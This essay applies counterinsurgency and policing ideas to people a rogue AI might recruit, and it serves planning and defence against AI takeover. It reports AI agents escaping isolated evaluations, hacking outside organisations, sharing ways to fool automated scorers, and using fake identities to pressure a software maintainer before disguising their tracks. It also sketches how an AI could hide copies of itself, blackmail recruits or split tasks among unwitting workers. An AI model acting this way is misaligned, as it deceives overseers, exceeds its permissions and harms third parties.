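# Using counterinsurgency methods against people recruited by a rogue AI

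## Insurgents, incumbents and an AI that needs people

An insurgency is an armed campaign by an organised group against a government it cannot beat in open battle. The insurgents ambush, sabotage, threaten and persuade, and try to outlast the government's will to fight. Writers on civil war call the government the incumbent, meaning the side that holds the courts, police, money and recognised authority when the conflict begins. Counterinsurgency is the incumbent's whole effort to end the insurgency, including the work of soldiers and, for much of the rest, police officers, prosecutors, intelligence services and negotiators.

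Many of the people who keep an insurgency going never fire a shot. They lend a barn for the night, sell food, carry letters, or tell the police they have seen nobody. An army with far better weapons can still fail if it does not know who the insurgents are or where they sleep, and it usually has to learn this from their neighbours. Mao Zedong, who led a guerrilla war in China before taking power in 1949, compared guerrillas to fish and the population to the water they live in.

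A good part of counterinsurgency deals with the people who help insurgents. The incumbent can punish them, promise them amnesty if they stop, shorten a sentence in return for testimony, pay for tips, or spread the suspicion that somebody in the group is already talking. Governments have tried all of these methods on people who helped human insurgents, and prosecutors have used several of them against criminal gangs. No government has yet had to try them on people who help an artificial intelligence, so it is not known whether they would work.

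### Why a rogue AI might need people

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues its own ends outside anyone's control. Researchers who plan for this usually call it "loss of control". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) takes its definition from that year's International AI Safety Report, which limits the term to cases where regaining control "is either extremely costly or impossible". This excludes a program that misbehaves until an engineer stops it.

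A rogue AI could copy itself, write software, move money and hold thousands of conversations at once without leaving the network. Physical tasks, such as getting through a locked door, are harder. Capable robots might do them one day, but people who already have access are easier to find.

In a hypothetical case, an AI has copied itself onto rented servers, paid for with stolen money, and is trying to get into the control network of a regional water company. The network is not connected to the internet, but a matchbox-sized device plugged into a socket inside the company's control building would connect it. The AI can design the device, order the parts and write the code, but it cannot assemble the device or carry it past the guard. It needs a technician to build it, a courier to take it across town, and a cleaner with a night pass to plug it in. All three then have to keep quiet, as does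 the supervisor who notices an unfamiliar box the next morning.

Anyone who does something for a rogue AI is a recruit, whether or not they know who they are working for. A collaborator is a recruit who knows, or deliberately avoids knowing, that they are helping a rogue AI do harm. If the courier thinks the parcel holds an ordinary router, the courier is a recruit but not a collaborator. The cleaner is a collaborator if they have guessed what the device is for and take the money without asking. The incumbent in this conflict consists of ordinary human institutions: police, courts, governments, and companies such as the one that owns the building.

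The AI resembles an insurgency mainly in this dependence on other people. Insurgents often share a language, a grievance or a family with the people who shelter them, but the cleaner may know the AI only as a name in a chat window and may never have heard of the courier. Evidence from wars and trials shows how people behaved towards human recruiters, so anything it suggests about people recruited by an AI is inference.

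### What AI agents had done by December 2026

An AI agent is a model with tools that let it act on its own output by running programs, browsing the web and sending messages. In 2026, agents from several leading companies entered computer systems without authorisation.

The largest known incident began inside OpenAI. In July the company was running several models through ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software and bring back a string of text as proof. OpenAI meant these agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways around them. They left notes for one another in an internal software store. They also exploited flaws in that store to reach the internet, and from there they broke into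 the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing how the agents had behaved. Two of them work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety research group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they count roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could fool it.

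Some of what happened there closely resembled recruitment. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments. It appointed others as "recruiters", which looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them into experiments likely to ruin their own tasks. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because the next step seemed unauthorised, then went ahead when a second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few agents read the board and left. But the recruits were all machines. One agent proposed politely emailing a dataset's human owner to ask for access, and invited objections. Another agent rejected the idea as social engineering, the manipulation of people to get past security.

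In a case from the same month, an AI agent tried to manipulate people. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, the people who approve changes, then created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer, who refused to accept the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. It also sent messages and files to other people to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

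If the maintainer had given in, they would have become a recruit without knowing it. But the conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately left internet access open and turned off the developers' filters against hacking, and in some runs a faulty task description had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI also could not determine when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

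Other companies reported similar incidents. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The count later rose to four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. All four incidents happened in evaluations that one outside partner had built, where a misconfiguration left the models connected to the internet even though their instructions described a simulation. Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had broken into another company's systems and made changes there, and OpenAI later notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have affected them, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. One OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare database, which HuffPost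 Greece describes as the first known AI intrusion into a government network. The Decoder reported that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

Agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language wiki for programmers and used its pages to swap ways of cheating on tasks. According to researchers quoted in Mint's *OpenAI bots took control of German website, found ways to bypass restrictions*, the site's moderator began deleting the pages in June, and the agents created backups. One outside expert called some of this a hacking attempt, which OpenAI disputes.

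Live Science's *Why is AI going on a hacking spree?* takes the calmer view that no model decided on its own to attack random targets, since researchers had given the models hacking tasks and the means to carry them out. That is right about how the activity began, but it is less reassuring that nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to target Hugging Face. Still, none of these systems was a rogue AI in the full sense, because the agents were mostly trying to succeed at tasks people had set them, and the people running the tests could stop the tests. AISI stopped its runs within an hour of the first alert.

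An AI agent can already hire strangers by posting paid errands itself on RentAHuman, a marketplace described in Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* (2026). But as of early December 2026, nobody appears to have documented an AI building up, on its own initiative, a group of people who know what they are part of. The closest cases are the pressure on the software maintainer and some case studies from Anthropic of models that steered a human co-worker or coached a human proxy. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from companies and testers reading the logs of their own experiments, and a few well-paid people who kept quiet would not appear in those logs.

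### Human helpers in existing emergency plans

Governments and researchers have started to plan for a rogue AI. Two of the more detailed efforts, a crisis exercise and a response framework, contain a lot of useful material on machines but very little on people who might be working for them.

RAND, an American policy research organisation, ran the Robot Insurgency exercise. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs over two months, starting in spring 2025. Each took two hours and required no preparation from players. In each run, 11 to 14 players acted as the principals of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

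The story has two turns. In the first, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. In the second, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

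Players focused mainly on who was responsible during the first turn, because the answers called for opposite policies. If China had launched the attack, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move in the Taiwan Strait, but if a rogue AI had, they wanted China's help at once in locking down networks. Victims of a real attack might also struggle to tell whether a person was directing the AI or it was acting on its own. According to HuffPost Greece, a single hacker recently used AI agents to break into the websites of more than 100 companies for about $5,000 in computing costs.

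The players wanted ways to shut down selected machines, fast analysis of unfamiliar AI models, communications that an AI could not corrupt, backups for finance, food and health care, and a back channel to Beijing. They also wanted ways to strike back, ranging from isolating one infected data centre to setting off electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area.

Two of the four groups discussed ordinary people, mainly as a public that might panic or help. Some players thought civilians could take part in a kind of civil defence and perhaps destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery, and the players reached no agreement. Smith and colleagues record no discussion of people on the AI's side, including how to find them, punish them or win them back. This is at least partly because the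 game's scenario included insurgents but no population that might support or hide them.

Gruetzemacher, of Wichita State University, begins at the point where prevention has failed. The framework separates accidental loss of control, in which automated systems interact too fast for anyone to oversee, from the adversarial kind, in which an AI works against human control. For accidents it recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash. An adversary calls for a ladder of escalation:

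| Severity | Measures against an adversarial AI |
|---|---|
| Class 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, use of other AIs as a countermeasure |
| Class 1 | Cutting or dividing networks, denying the AI computing power, an internationally coordinated response |
| Class 2 | Shutting down power and production, and accepting catastrophic collateral damage |

The measures target the framework's five survival dependencies, all of them infrastructure: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production, and power. Once the measures have contained the AI, the incumbent still has to eliminate it before restoring service, or the crisis starts again. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that has hidden pieces of itself on consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the AI when restrictions ease.

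The framework does mention persuasion as a route of attack. Building on work by Michael Vermeer and Chad Heitzenrater at RAND, Gruetzemacher argues that engineers can base defences on physical and mathematical limits that no intelligence can get around. An AI blocked from dependable routes must then use uncertain ones, such as manipulating people. To address that remaining danger, Gruetzemacher relies mainly on regulating dual-use technologies, which have both peaceful and destructive uses, such as equipment for engineering organisms. Such regulation limits what a persuaded person can obtain but provides no way to deal with the person.

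Other plans exist, from RAND, the research organisation Apollo Research and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, so two documents are not enough to establish what every planner has considered. But the gap in these two matters more if the argument about closed routes is correct. The water company in the invented case had sensibly kept its control network off the internet, so the AI looked for a cleaner to recruit. Better engineering would make anyone with a pass more valuable to the AI. Gruetzemacher suggests, for example, that restarting a power plant after an emergency shutdown should require two separate physical authorisations. One bribed employee could not then restart the plant alone, but the scheme would fail if both key-holders worked for the AI.

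Help from recruits could also outlast the measures on the ladder. If the authorities seized the AI's servers the day after the cleaner's visit, the device would still be in its socket. If the technician had kept a copy of the AI on a disconnected disk, a network shutdown wouldn't affect it, and the technician could plug the disk in once the power came back.

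## What advantages human institutions would hold

Incumbents in civil wars are often short of information, but they have judges who can sentence a person for sheltering an insurgent, officials who can pardon that person, and police who will still be there next year. Counterinsurgency methods rely on all of this. The case for using them on people who help a rogue AI rests on five claims:

1. Human institutions can punish and pardon people under law, and the AI cannot.
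2. They can protect people physically, for years if necessary.
3. They can meet people face to face.
4. The AI needs recruits for some tasks, and any recruit may fail it or give it away.
5. The recruits are a group of allies, which the incumbent can split.

If all five claims are true, human institutions would start the conflict as the incumbent and could offer recruits things the AI could not match. Nobody has tested the claims against a real rogue AI. The evidence comes from espionage, security engineering and human wars, and it supports some claims much better than others.

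### Punishment and pardon

A prosecutor can charge the cleaner from the water company, a court can send them to prison, and a head of state can pardon them. A pardon also binds others, such as the next prosecutor. The AI could promise to keep quiet about the device, but it cannot stop a trial. Human institutions hold this legal advantage wherever the courts still work.

But the AI could frighten and reward people without any law. It could publish a recruit's secrets, empty their bank account or pay somebody to hurt them, and it could pay well for obedience. Insurgents usually start without courts too. David Galula, a French officer who fought in Algeria and one of the best-known writers on counterinsurgency, thought people's loyalty depended on questions such as which side would win and which side threatened them most, according to Government Executive's *Five Rules of Counterinsurgency*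 (2007). A side can look likely to win and be the greater threat without having courts.

Galula also noticed that insurgents benefit from never having governed, because people judge a government by what it has done and insurgents by what they say (Holmes, The Diplomat, 2013). A rogue AI could promise the cleaner a comfortable life after its victory, and nobody could check. It could also imitate officials. Recruits might doubt any offer of a pardon, but a real prosecutor would have a harder time convincing the cleaner if a fake "prosecutor" had already called to offer one.

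### Protection

Police can guard a frightened witness's home, and a government can move the witness to another city and pay the rent for ten years. An AI without robots would have to hire people to do either, and would then depend on them.

Hiding a witness gets harder if the AI can read records. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, quotes the writer David Ignatius on how stored data exposes spies, since cameras record an officer's route long before and after a secret delivery and analysts can later search the recordings for odd patterns. Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA case officer, adds that AI makes such searches quick and automatic. A relocated family would leave similar traces through its lease, phones and school records.

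Distance would help a government less against a rogue AI than against guerrillas. Under Galula's rules, a government works area by area because it never has enough troops for the whole country. That makes sense against fighters who must sleep somewhere nearby. A rogue AI could threaten a recruit in any town by phone, so clearing one district would not make the people in it safe.

Even if the AI found a relocated witness, it would need somebody to go to the new address to harm them physically, and that person might tell the authorities. Physical protection should therefore work fairly well until the AI has machines or armed followers of its own. It is much less effective against blackmail or a ruined credit record.

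### Meeting in person

The cleaner can walk into a police station and see who works there, which they can't do with a name in a chat window. Mulligan argues that AI will make meeting in person more valuable to intelligence services, for three largely separate reasons. Once every country can afford good electronic spying, a human source gives an extra edge. When false material is everywhere, an officer who has known a source for years can judge what that source reports. And if AI makes electronic communications unsafe, spies can go back to leaving packages in agreed places. Mulligan is writing about what intelligence officers should do and mostly assumes that AI has not killed or subjugated humanity, so the argument applies only to a conflict that humans have not yet lost.

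An AI could compensate for its lack of physical presence by building relationships with many people at once. *The Digital Case Officer* (2025) predicts that AI will manage hundreds of trust-building conversations simultaneously, which no human officer could do. The paper comes from SCSP, an American think tank that wants US intelligence to adopt such systems, and its prediction is not backed by measured results.

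Ingram's *The Handler Was the App* describes a lawsuit filed in federal court in California by the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old man who came to believe that Google's chatbot Gemini was conscious, in love with him and held captive. According to the suit, Gemini told Gavalas to cut off his family and gave him missions. In September 2025 he drove, armed, to a storage facility near Miami's airport to intercept a truck that never came. He died by suicide three days later. Google says that Gemini repeatedly identified itself as an AI and referred him to a crisis line, and no court has decided the case. Gemini is a commercial product, not a rogue AI, but if the allegations are true, a chatbot can get a person to go armed to a particular place without any in-person contact.

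Ingram, who led the US State Department's office for countering violent extremism, sees the Gavalas case as an argument for more human contact. Governments fight terrorist networks by blacklisting organisations, blocking money and removing posts. Those measures would not have reached Gavalas, who belonged to no organisation, but somebody close to him might have noticed the state he was in. Ingram imagines a school counsellor worried about a pupil in a similar state and calls her "the last sensor we've got". Governments can still neglect this advantage, and Ingram points out that in July 2025 the US government cut $18.5 million from the programme behind the guidance such counsellors learn from.

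In-person contact also produces information that nobody else has. Ingram cites a Cambridge study by Antonia Juelich, who learned how the Nigerian armed group Boko Haram uses chatbots from 57 interviews with 27 former members of the group and a rival faction. The study depended on former members being willing to talk. Juelich had no computer logs, so she couldn't determine how much the chatbots helped.

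The AI might watch such meetings through hacked cameras. Mulligan thinks software could flag two people passing each other as a possible exchange, identify the stranger by face and start tracking them. But scores of people drop paper cups in a city every day, and a camera can't show which cup has a memory card glued inside. In a footnote, Mulligan suggests an AI could pay people nearby a small fee to go and look, though it would then need recruits for surveillance too.

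### The need for recruits

The incumbent's other strengths are useful only because the AI depends on people. If the AI could do everything itself, pardoning a cleaner it had recruited would not hinder it.

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater set out the security engineering that Gruetzemacher builds on. They summarise a report they wrote for RAND in 2025 and call its central idea a hypothesis. The safeguards would rest on limits such as calculations that take too long and signals that cannot pass through a metal enclosure. Engineers would then add rules for communication and working practices that people can follow, and state exactly what they assume the attacker can do.

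In one example, Alice and Bob exchange a secret message, and an AI named AIvan tries to read it. If AIvan can find stored keys, they move the keys offline. As AIvan's assumed abilities grow, they add shielding and encryption meant to resist quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, a truly random key that is as long as the message and used only once. No amount of computing can recover the message without that key, so AIvan might try to get it from a person.

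Vermeer and Heitzenrater expect persuasion to be a poor route for a rogue AI, because success is "not assured" and an attempt may alert the defenders. It is even less promising when several people must approve an action or when a secret is split between them. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) similarly recommends that approvals go through a separate channel or a physical device, so that one manipulated operator cannot hand over critical authority. It accepts, however, that many attempts at persuasion would make weak systems fail faster.

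How risky recruiting is depends heavily on whether people report an approach. Suppose that the AI needs to fill three jobs, that it goes down a list of candidates for each until somebody agrees, and that a single report ruins the plan. If each candidate agrees with probability *p* and each refuser reports with probability *r*, the chance of filling one job before anybody reports is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*). The chance of filling all three is that number cubed. With invented figures, and one candidate in ten agreeing:

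| Refusers who report the approach | Chance of filling one job | Chance of filling all three |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 77% |
| 10% | 53% | 15% |
| 50% | 18% | 0.6% |

Real recruitment would be messier because the AI would choose its candidates, learn from refusals and disguise the job. A cleaner who thinks they are plugging in an ordinary router has little reason to call the police. Even if someone did report the AI, an ignored report might not disrupt its plan. But the figures in the last column vary so widely that a trusted place to report odd requests could matter more than making people harder to persuade.

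*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the RAND report, is more skeptical of the whole approach. Many of the proposed safeguards have already failed against humans. For example, the malicious software Stuxnet got into equipment that its owners had kept off the internet. RAND's method also calls for repeated, thorough security reviews, which might take years, while an AI's abilities could grow much faster. It would require extra people around power stations, water supplies and weapons, but many leaders do not yet take the danger seriously. The commentary supports making an AI persuade several people in a row, but questions whether this can reduce the AI's chances of success as much as RAND suggests.

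Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, ran a role-playing experiment in which he played an AI trying to talk a human gatekeeper into letting it out of a box. He often won, but some gatekeepers held out. This fits the view that persuasion is uncertain, but that uncertainty offers little protection if the AI can keep finding new gatekeepers.

Easily replaced recruits weaken the argument further. If the police arrest a courier, the AI loses a fee and a parcel, and it can already post another errand online. Someone with a night pass to a control building is much harder to replace. The incumbent would gain most by concentrating on the few people with rare access.

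### Whether there is a group to split

People who shelter insurgents often know one another, so an incumbent that wins over a village elder may win the elder's relatives too. The AI's recruits may not know one another. If so, the incumbent could not turn them against each other and would have to win them over one at a time, but it could still separate each of them from the AI. Case officers sort spies' motives into money, ideology, compromise (blackmail) and ego, and each motive would call for a different offer. For example, a courier who works only for the fee might leave for a larger one.

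The AI might also turn human institutions against each other. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical parallels for advanced AI, discusses Francisco Pizarro's conquest of the Inca Empire in the 1530s. Pizarro had a few hundred men, while the Inca ruler Atahualpa had an army, officials and millions of subjects. But the empire was in the middle of a civil war, and disease had weakened its people. Pizarro captured Atahualpa and exploited the empire's divisions. This is a single case, selected because the small side won, but it shows that holding the institutions at the start does not guarantee much if they are fighting each other.

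Human institutions today are at least as divided. Given the dilemma over China in the Robot Insurgency exercise, an AI that could make its attack look Chinese might split the incumbent before the incumbent identified any of the AI's recruits.

### How an AI differs from an insurgent leader

A human insurgent leader can go to prison, grow old or accept a government post in return for peace. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), Generous, Cook and Pruet of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory doubt that threats would work on a powerful rogue AI. They point out that deterrence needs an opponent who notices a threat, weighs the consequences and changes course. Sanctions, lawsuits or even bombs may pose little threat to an AI that can copy itself and secure its own computing power. Punishment would still work on its recruits, who can be jailed or have their bank accounts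 frozen.

Gruetzemacher is more hopeful, arguing that stronger defences would deter a hostile AI because it could not be sure a takeover would succeed. The two views are compatible, since an AI might be indifferent to punishment and still avoid a plan that is likely to fail. If so, making recruits unreliable could discourage it even though nobody could threaten it directly.

Peace talks would be difficult as well. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein starts from a standard theory that two sides fight, even though a deal would suit both better, because they misjudge each other's strength or cannot trust each other to keep the deal. Goldstein expects both problems to be especially likely between humans and AI, since an AI's abilities are hard to measure and its workings are hard to interpret. Players in the Robot Insurgency exercise ran into this difficulty when they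 wanted an analysis of the AI's psychology before deciding how to communicate with it, but had none.

A human leader cannot talk to every sympathiser personally and has to trust lieutenants, who make good targets for an incumbent because they know many names. An AI that handled every recruit itself would have no lieutenants. It may also know the incumbent's methods in advance. Generous and colleagues complain that developers train AI on the practices defenders use to detect malicious behaviour, and compare this to handing an enemy the war plans.

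### The case for ordinary policing

Three people who take money to build, carry and plug in a device do not look much like a rebellion. Plakoudas (2014), in *Strategy in Counter Insurgency*, uses a definition of insurgency in which an armed, organised movement wages a long political and military struggle to weaken a government's control and legitimacy while increasing its own. In his lecture notes, the political scientist Yuri Zhukov excludes organised crime and "lone wolves" from insurgency and describes insurgents as seeking to change the political order, whereas the courier wants to be paid. Under these definitions, the water company is dealing with bribery and sabotage, which detectives should investigate.

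The record of policing supports this view. In *How Terrorist Groups End*, Jones and Libicki (2008) found that, of the terrorist groups that had ended since 1968, 43% had joined the political process and 40% had ended because local police and intelligence agencies arrested or killed key members. Military force was rarely the main reason. A rogue AI may be unable to join the political process, for the reasons Goldstein gives, and arresting its key members would leave the AI running. But the figures are still a good reason not to treat every organised threat as a war.

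Defenders of the insurgency model can answer that insurgencies are changing. In *The Challenges of Next-Gen Insurgency*, Metz (2024) argues that governments still expect something like Mao's rural war, while future insurgents will form global networks and fight largely on social media. Scattered helpers who meet only online would fit that description. It may also be that only the AI has a political aim. If it is trying to take control of a region's water and power, the people it hires serve that aim, whatever they think they are doing.

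Policing is nonetheless the better model at the start. Detectives know how to follow payments to people who work for money, and Zhukov counts the police among counterinsurgents anyway. An amnesty for a whole class of people would make little sense if the AI had only bribed three workers, and talk of war might tempt officials to punish people who had done nothing. The insurgency model becomes more useful if recruits come to share a cause, hide one another or live where the AI can protect them. Neither model fits a case like Gavalas's very well, since there was no gang to infiltrate and no payment to trace.

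### When humans would stop being the incumbent

The AI could erode the five advantages separately, and in different ways.

| If the AI gained | Humans could lose |
|---|---|
| Better persuasion and forgery | Recruits' trust in any official who contacts them remotely, and some chances to detect an approach |
| Capable robots | The AI's dependence on recruits for physical work, and much of the value of a police guard |
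| Control of networks, payments or power | Secure communications, hidden addresses and eventually the means to run courts and pay police |
| Territory | The ability to punish, pardon, protect or meet people there |
| Political support | The willingness of juries, officials and lawmakers to treat helping the AI as a crime |

Of these advantages, face-to-face contact should hold up best as the AI's abilities improve, and may even become more valuable. The AI's need for human recruits is the most fragile, because good enough robots would remove most of it even if human institutions kept working. Political support for the AI could do the most complete damage to the legal advantage. If a parliament made it lawful to work for the AI, recruits would not need a pardon for doing so.

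Humans could lose incumbency in one region and keep it elsewhere. Gruetzemacher thinks an AI would need all five of its survival dependencies to operate worldwide, but might survive locally with only some of them. Galula's questions offer a rough test for any one place. Once people there expect the AI to win, and fear it more than they fear the police, a pardon from the capital means little. Zhukov's notes don't count deposed regimes as counterinsurgents, and a human government in exile shouldn't count as one either, even if it keeps issuing pardons. Gruetzemacher also has a category for cases in which regaining control is impossible, and in those cases humans would certainly no longer be the incumbent.

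In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux warns that there may be no "clear, dramatic moment" when people lose the ability to decide for themselves, and that the loss might even feel convenient. Judges and ministers could carry on with their usual work after an AI had begun to make most of the decisions, and a recruit's lawyer might notice the change before the ministers did.

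Legal authority is also of little use without the means to exercise it. Players in the Robot Insurgency exercise thought the United States had neither a plan nor the tools to find compromised systems and shut them down, and that it would depend on private network owners for information. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* argues that containment has to be in place beforehand, because nobody will be able to regain control of an AI that improves very quickly. The human side of the defence needs similar preparation. A witness protection office that can work on paper, or a counter where a nervous cleaner can talk to a police officer, takes time to set up and would be hard to improvise once the phones had stopped working.

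## Who the recruits would be and what they would know

Case officers sort spies by motive, but an incumbent dealing with an AI's recruits would also need to work out how much each of them knows. The courier and the cleaner at the water company both work for money, but only the cleaner has guessed what the device is for, so the two would react differently to a warning, a threat or a pardon. Sorting recruits by knowledge and motive together gives five kinds:

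- An unwitting worker does a job without knowing that it serves a rogue AI.
- A knowing hireling works for money and knows, or avoids knowing, that the job helps a rogue AI do harm.
- A coerced recruit helps because the AI has threatened them.
- An attached recruit helps because of a bond they feel with the AI.
- A convinced recruit helps because they believe in what the AI is trying to do.

Recruits would have a mix of these motives and could move from one kind of recruit to another. A courier who gets a second, stranger job might guess that the employer is a rogue AI and carry on for the money. The AI could then threaten to tell the police about the first two jobs, and the hireling would become a coerced recruit.

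### Unwitting workers

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) explains how an AI could keep its workers ignorant by breaking a crime into small jobs and giving each one to a different person. In one example, an AI planning a terrorist attack on a sports event hires people to buy fertiliser, buy a backpack, rent storage space, find out where the event is and buy tickets. All five jobs are legal, and a person who knows about only one of them has no way of knowing that an attack is planned.

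English law calls such a person an innocent agent, someone who carries out a criminal act for another person without knowing it is criminal. Krook's oldest example is the case of Saunders, who gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and handed the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murdering the child. His wife was not guilty because she did not know about the poison.

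When an AI does the planning, there may be nobody higher up to convict. Krook, who writes mainly about UK law, considers five scenarios: an agent that commits a crime while pursuing a lawful instruction, a user who deliberately orders a crime, a user nobody can identify, a group of users, and a chain of agents instructing one another. Each scenario has four actors (the user, the AI, its developer and the human worker), which makes 20 combinations of scenario and actor. Only the user who orders a crime is clearly liable. In ten combinations, liability depends on what the actor knew, intended or neglected, and in the other nine the actor is not liable.

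These numbers make the gap in the law look larger than it is. Five of the nine are the AI itself, which no court can convict in any scenario, and the 20 combinations are not equally likely. In all five scenarios, the human worker's liability depends on what the worker knew, which is a more useful result. Krook also points out that if the user is unidentifiable, the worker may be the only person the police can find, so the police have a strong incentive to hold the worker responsible. They would have the same incentive if a rogue AI were acting for nobody.

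Prosecuting unwitting workers would usually be a mistake, because most of them would probably stop once somebody they trust explained what the job was for. They could also tell investigators the delivery address, the account that paid them and the exact wording of their instructions. Each detail would be of little use alone, but an investigator with all five workers' messages might be able to reconstruct the plan.

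### Hiring through a marketplace

RentAHuman, the marketplace where AI agents can post errands, would be an obvious place to look for such workers. Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched it in early February 2026, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* reported that the platform soon claimed 81,000 registered workers and about 80 active agents. By July it claimed more than 776,000 sign-ups, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), and in early December its home page advertised more than 787,000 profiles.

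There is much less evidence of people doing any work. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers the 303 listings that were public on 20 February. Of these, 37 were marked "completed", but 35 of those showed no worker hired. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) covers 981 listings found on 31 May. All but one were on RentAHuman, and 531 were already marked "cancelled". Neither study could show whether anybody did the work, and RentAHuman's home page gives no count of finished tasks.

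At least one agent got its errand done. According to Semafor, it was helping to run a convention, detected that the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more. The WIRED reporter Reece Rogers spent two days offering his services to AI agents and earned nothing. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that one agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers, then sent ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated.

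With so many people signed up and so few jobs, a rogue AI would probably have plenty of applicants. They would struggle to tell who was hiring them. Mehta and Deshkumar traced 99 of the 303 listings to channels built for software, which people can also use. The platform still labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human. One automated system posted seven listings that told workers to phone a public library and send their answers to a program. Those calls look harmless, but a rogue AI could use the same arrangement to learn when a building is empty.

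The marketplace also collects information that could help an investigator. YeckehZaare counted 779 listings that described an actual task, and found that 37% asked for a photograph as proof of the work and 31% for proof of the worker's identity. These requests intrude on workers' privacy, but they could also let police find and warn people who didn't know who they were working for. An AI that understood this would try to hire somewhere with fewer records.

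### Knowing hirelings

Some RentAHuman listings are for plainly dishonest work. Mehta and Deshkumar describe one that offered $60 an hour to impersonate somebody in job interviews and daily meetings, and required discretion. A related listing drew 72 applications, and another, for creating Gmail accounts in bulk, drew 87. The applicants might not have gone on to do the work, and people rather than AI agents may well have posted the listings. But the response suggests that a recruiter doesn't always need a convincing cover story. Russian intelligence services have also found people online who would commit sabotage for money.

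A hireling weighs money against risk, so a higher payment or a realistic chance of prison could change the decision. Not being paid could change it too. One of the two researchers completed a listed task, which was to follow an Instagram page, sent in proof and was never paid. A rogue AI that needed the same person twice would have to pay more reliably.

After several jobs, a recruit who works for money might know a good deal about where the money comes from and what the AI tends to need. They might also know other recruits, if the AI had brought them together. But they may invent information for money, so investigators would have to check what the recruit said.

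### Coerced recruits

There is little evidence on coercion by AI. Krook cites an experiment in which an AI system threatened to reveal a user's affair, and a real incident in which an agent published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code. Neither case involved forcing a person to commit a crime. These cases and the pressure on the software maintainer in AISI's tests make blackmail by a rogue AI plausible, but give little indication of how often it would work.

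Coerced recruits have the best reason to leave, but they need protection first. If the AI has threatened violence, police can guard them. If it has threatened to expose a secret, the recruit may have to tell a partner or an employer before the AI does. In English law, the defence of duress covers threats of death or serious injury, but not threats to expose a secret. A blackmailed recruit could therefore keep quiet for fear of both the AI and prosecution.

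The threats would be useful evidence. If the AI quoted from the cleaner's medical file, investigators would know to look for a break-in at the clinic.

### Attached recruits

In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had spent weeks talking to Sarai, a companion he had created in the chatbot app Replika. Krook recounts that Chail told Sarai he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, and the chatbot replied, "That's very wise." When he doubted that he could get in, it told him he could. Police arrested him in the castle grounds (Krook mistakenly says Buckingham Palace). The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime.

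Chail had a mental illness, and Krook's account does not suggest that the plan came from Sarai, so this is not a case of recruitment. It better supports the claim that a chatbot's approval can strengthen a person's resolve. Chail also described his plan in messages that investigators could read afterwards, which shows how much a person attached to a chatbot might be able to reveal. A recruit who had talked to a rogue AI every night for months might hold the best available record of its goals and how it persuades people.

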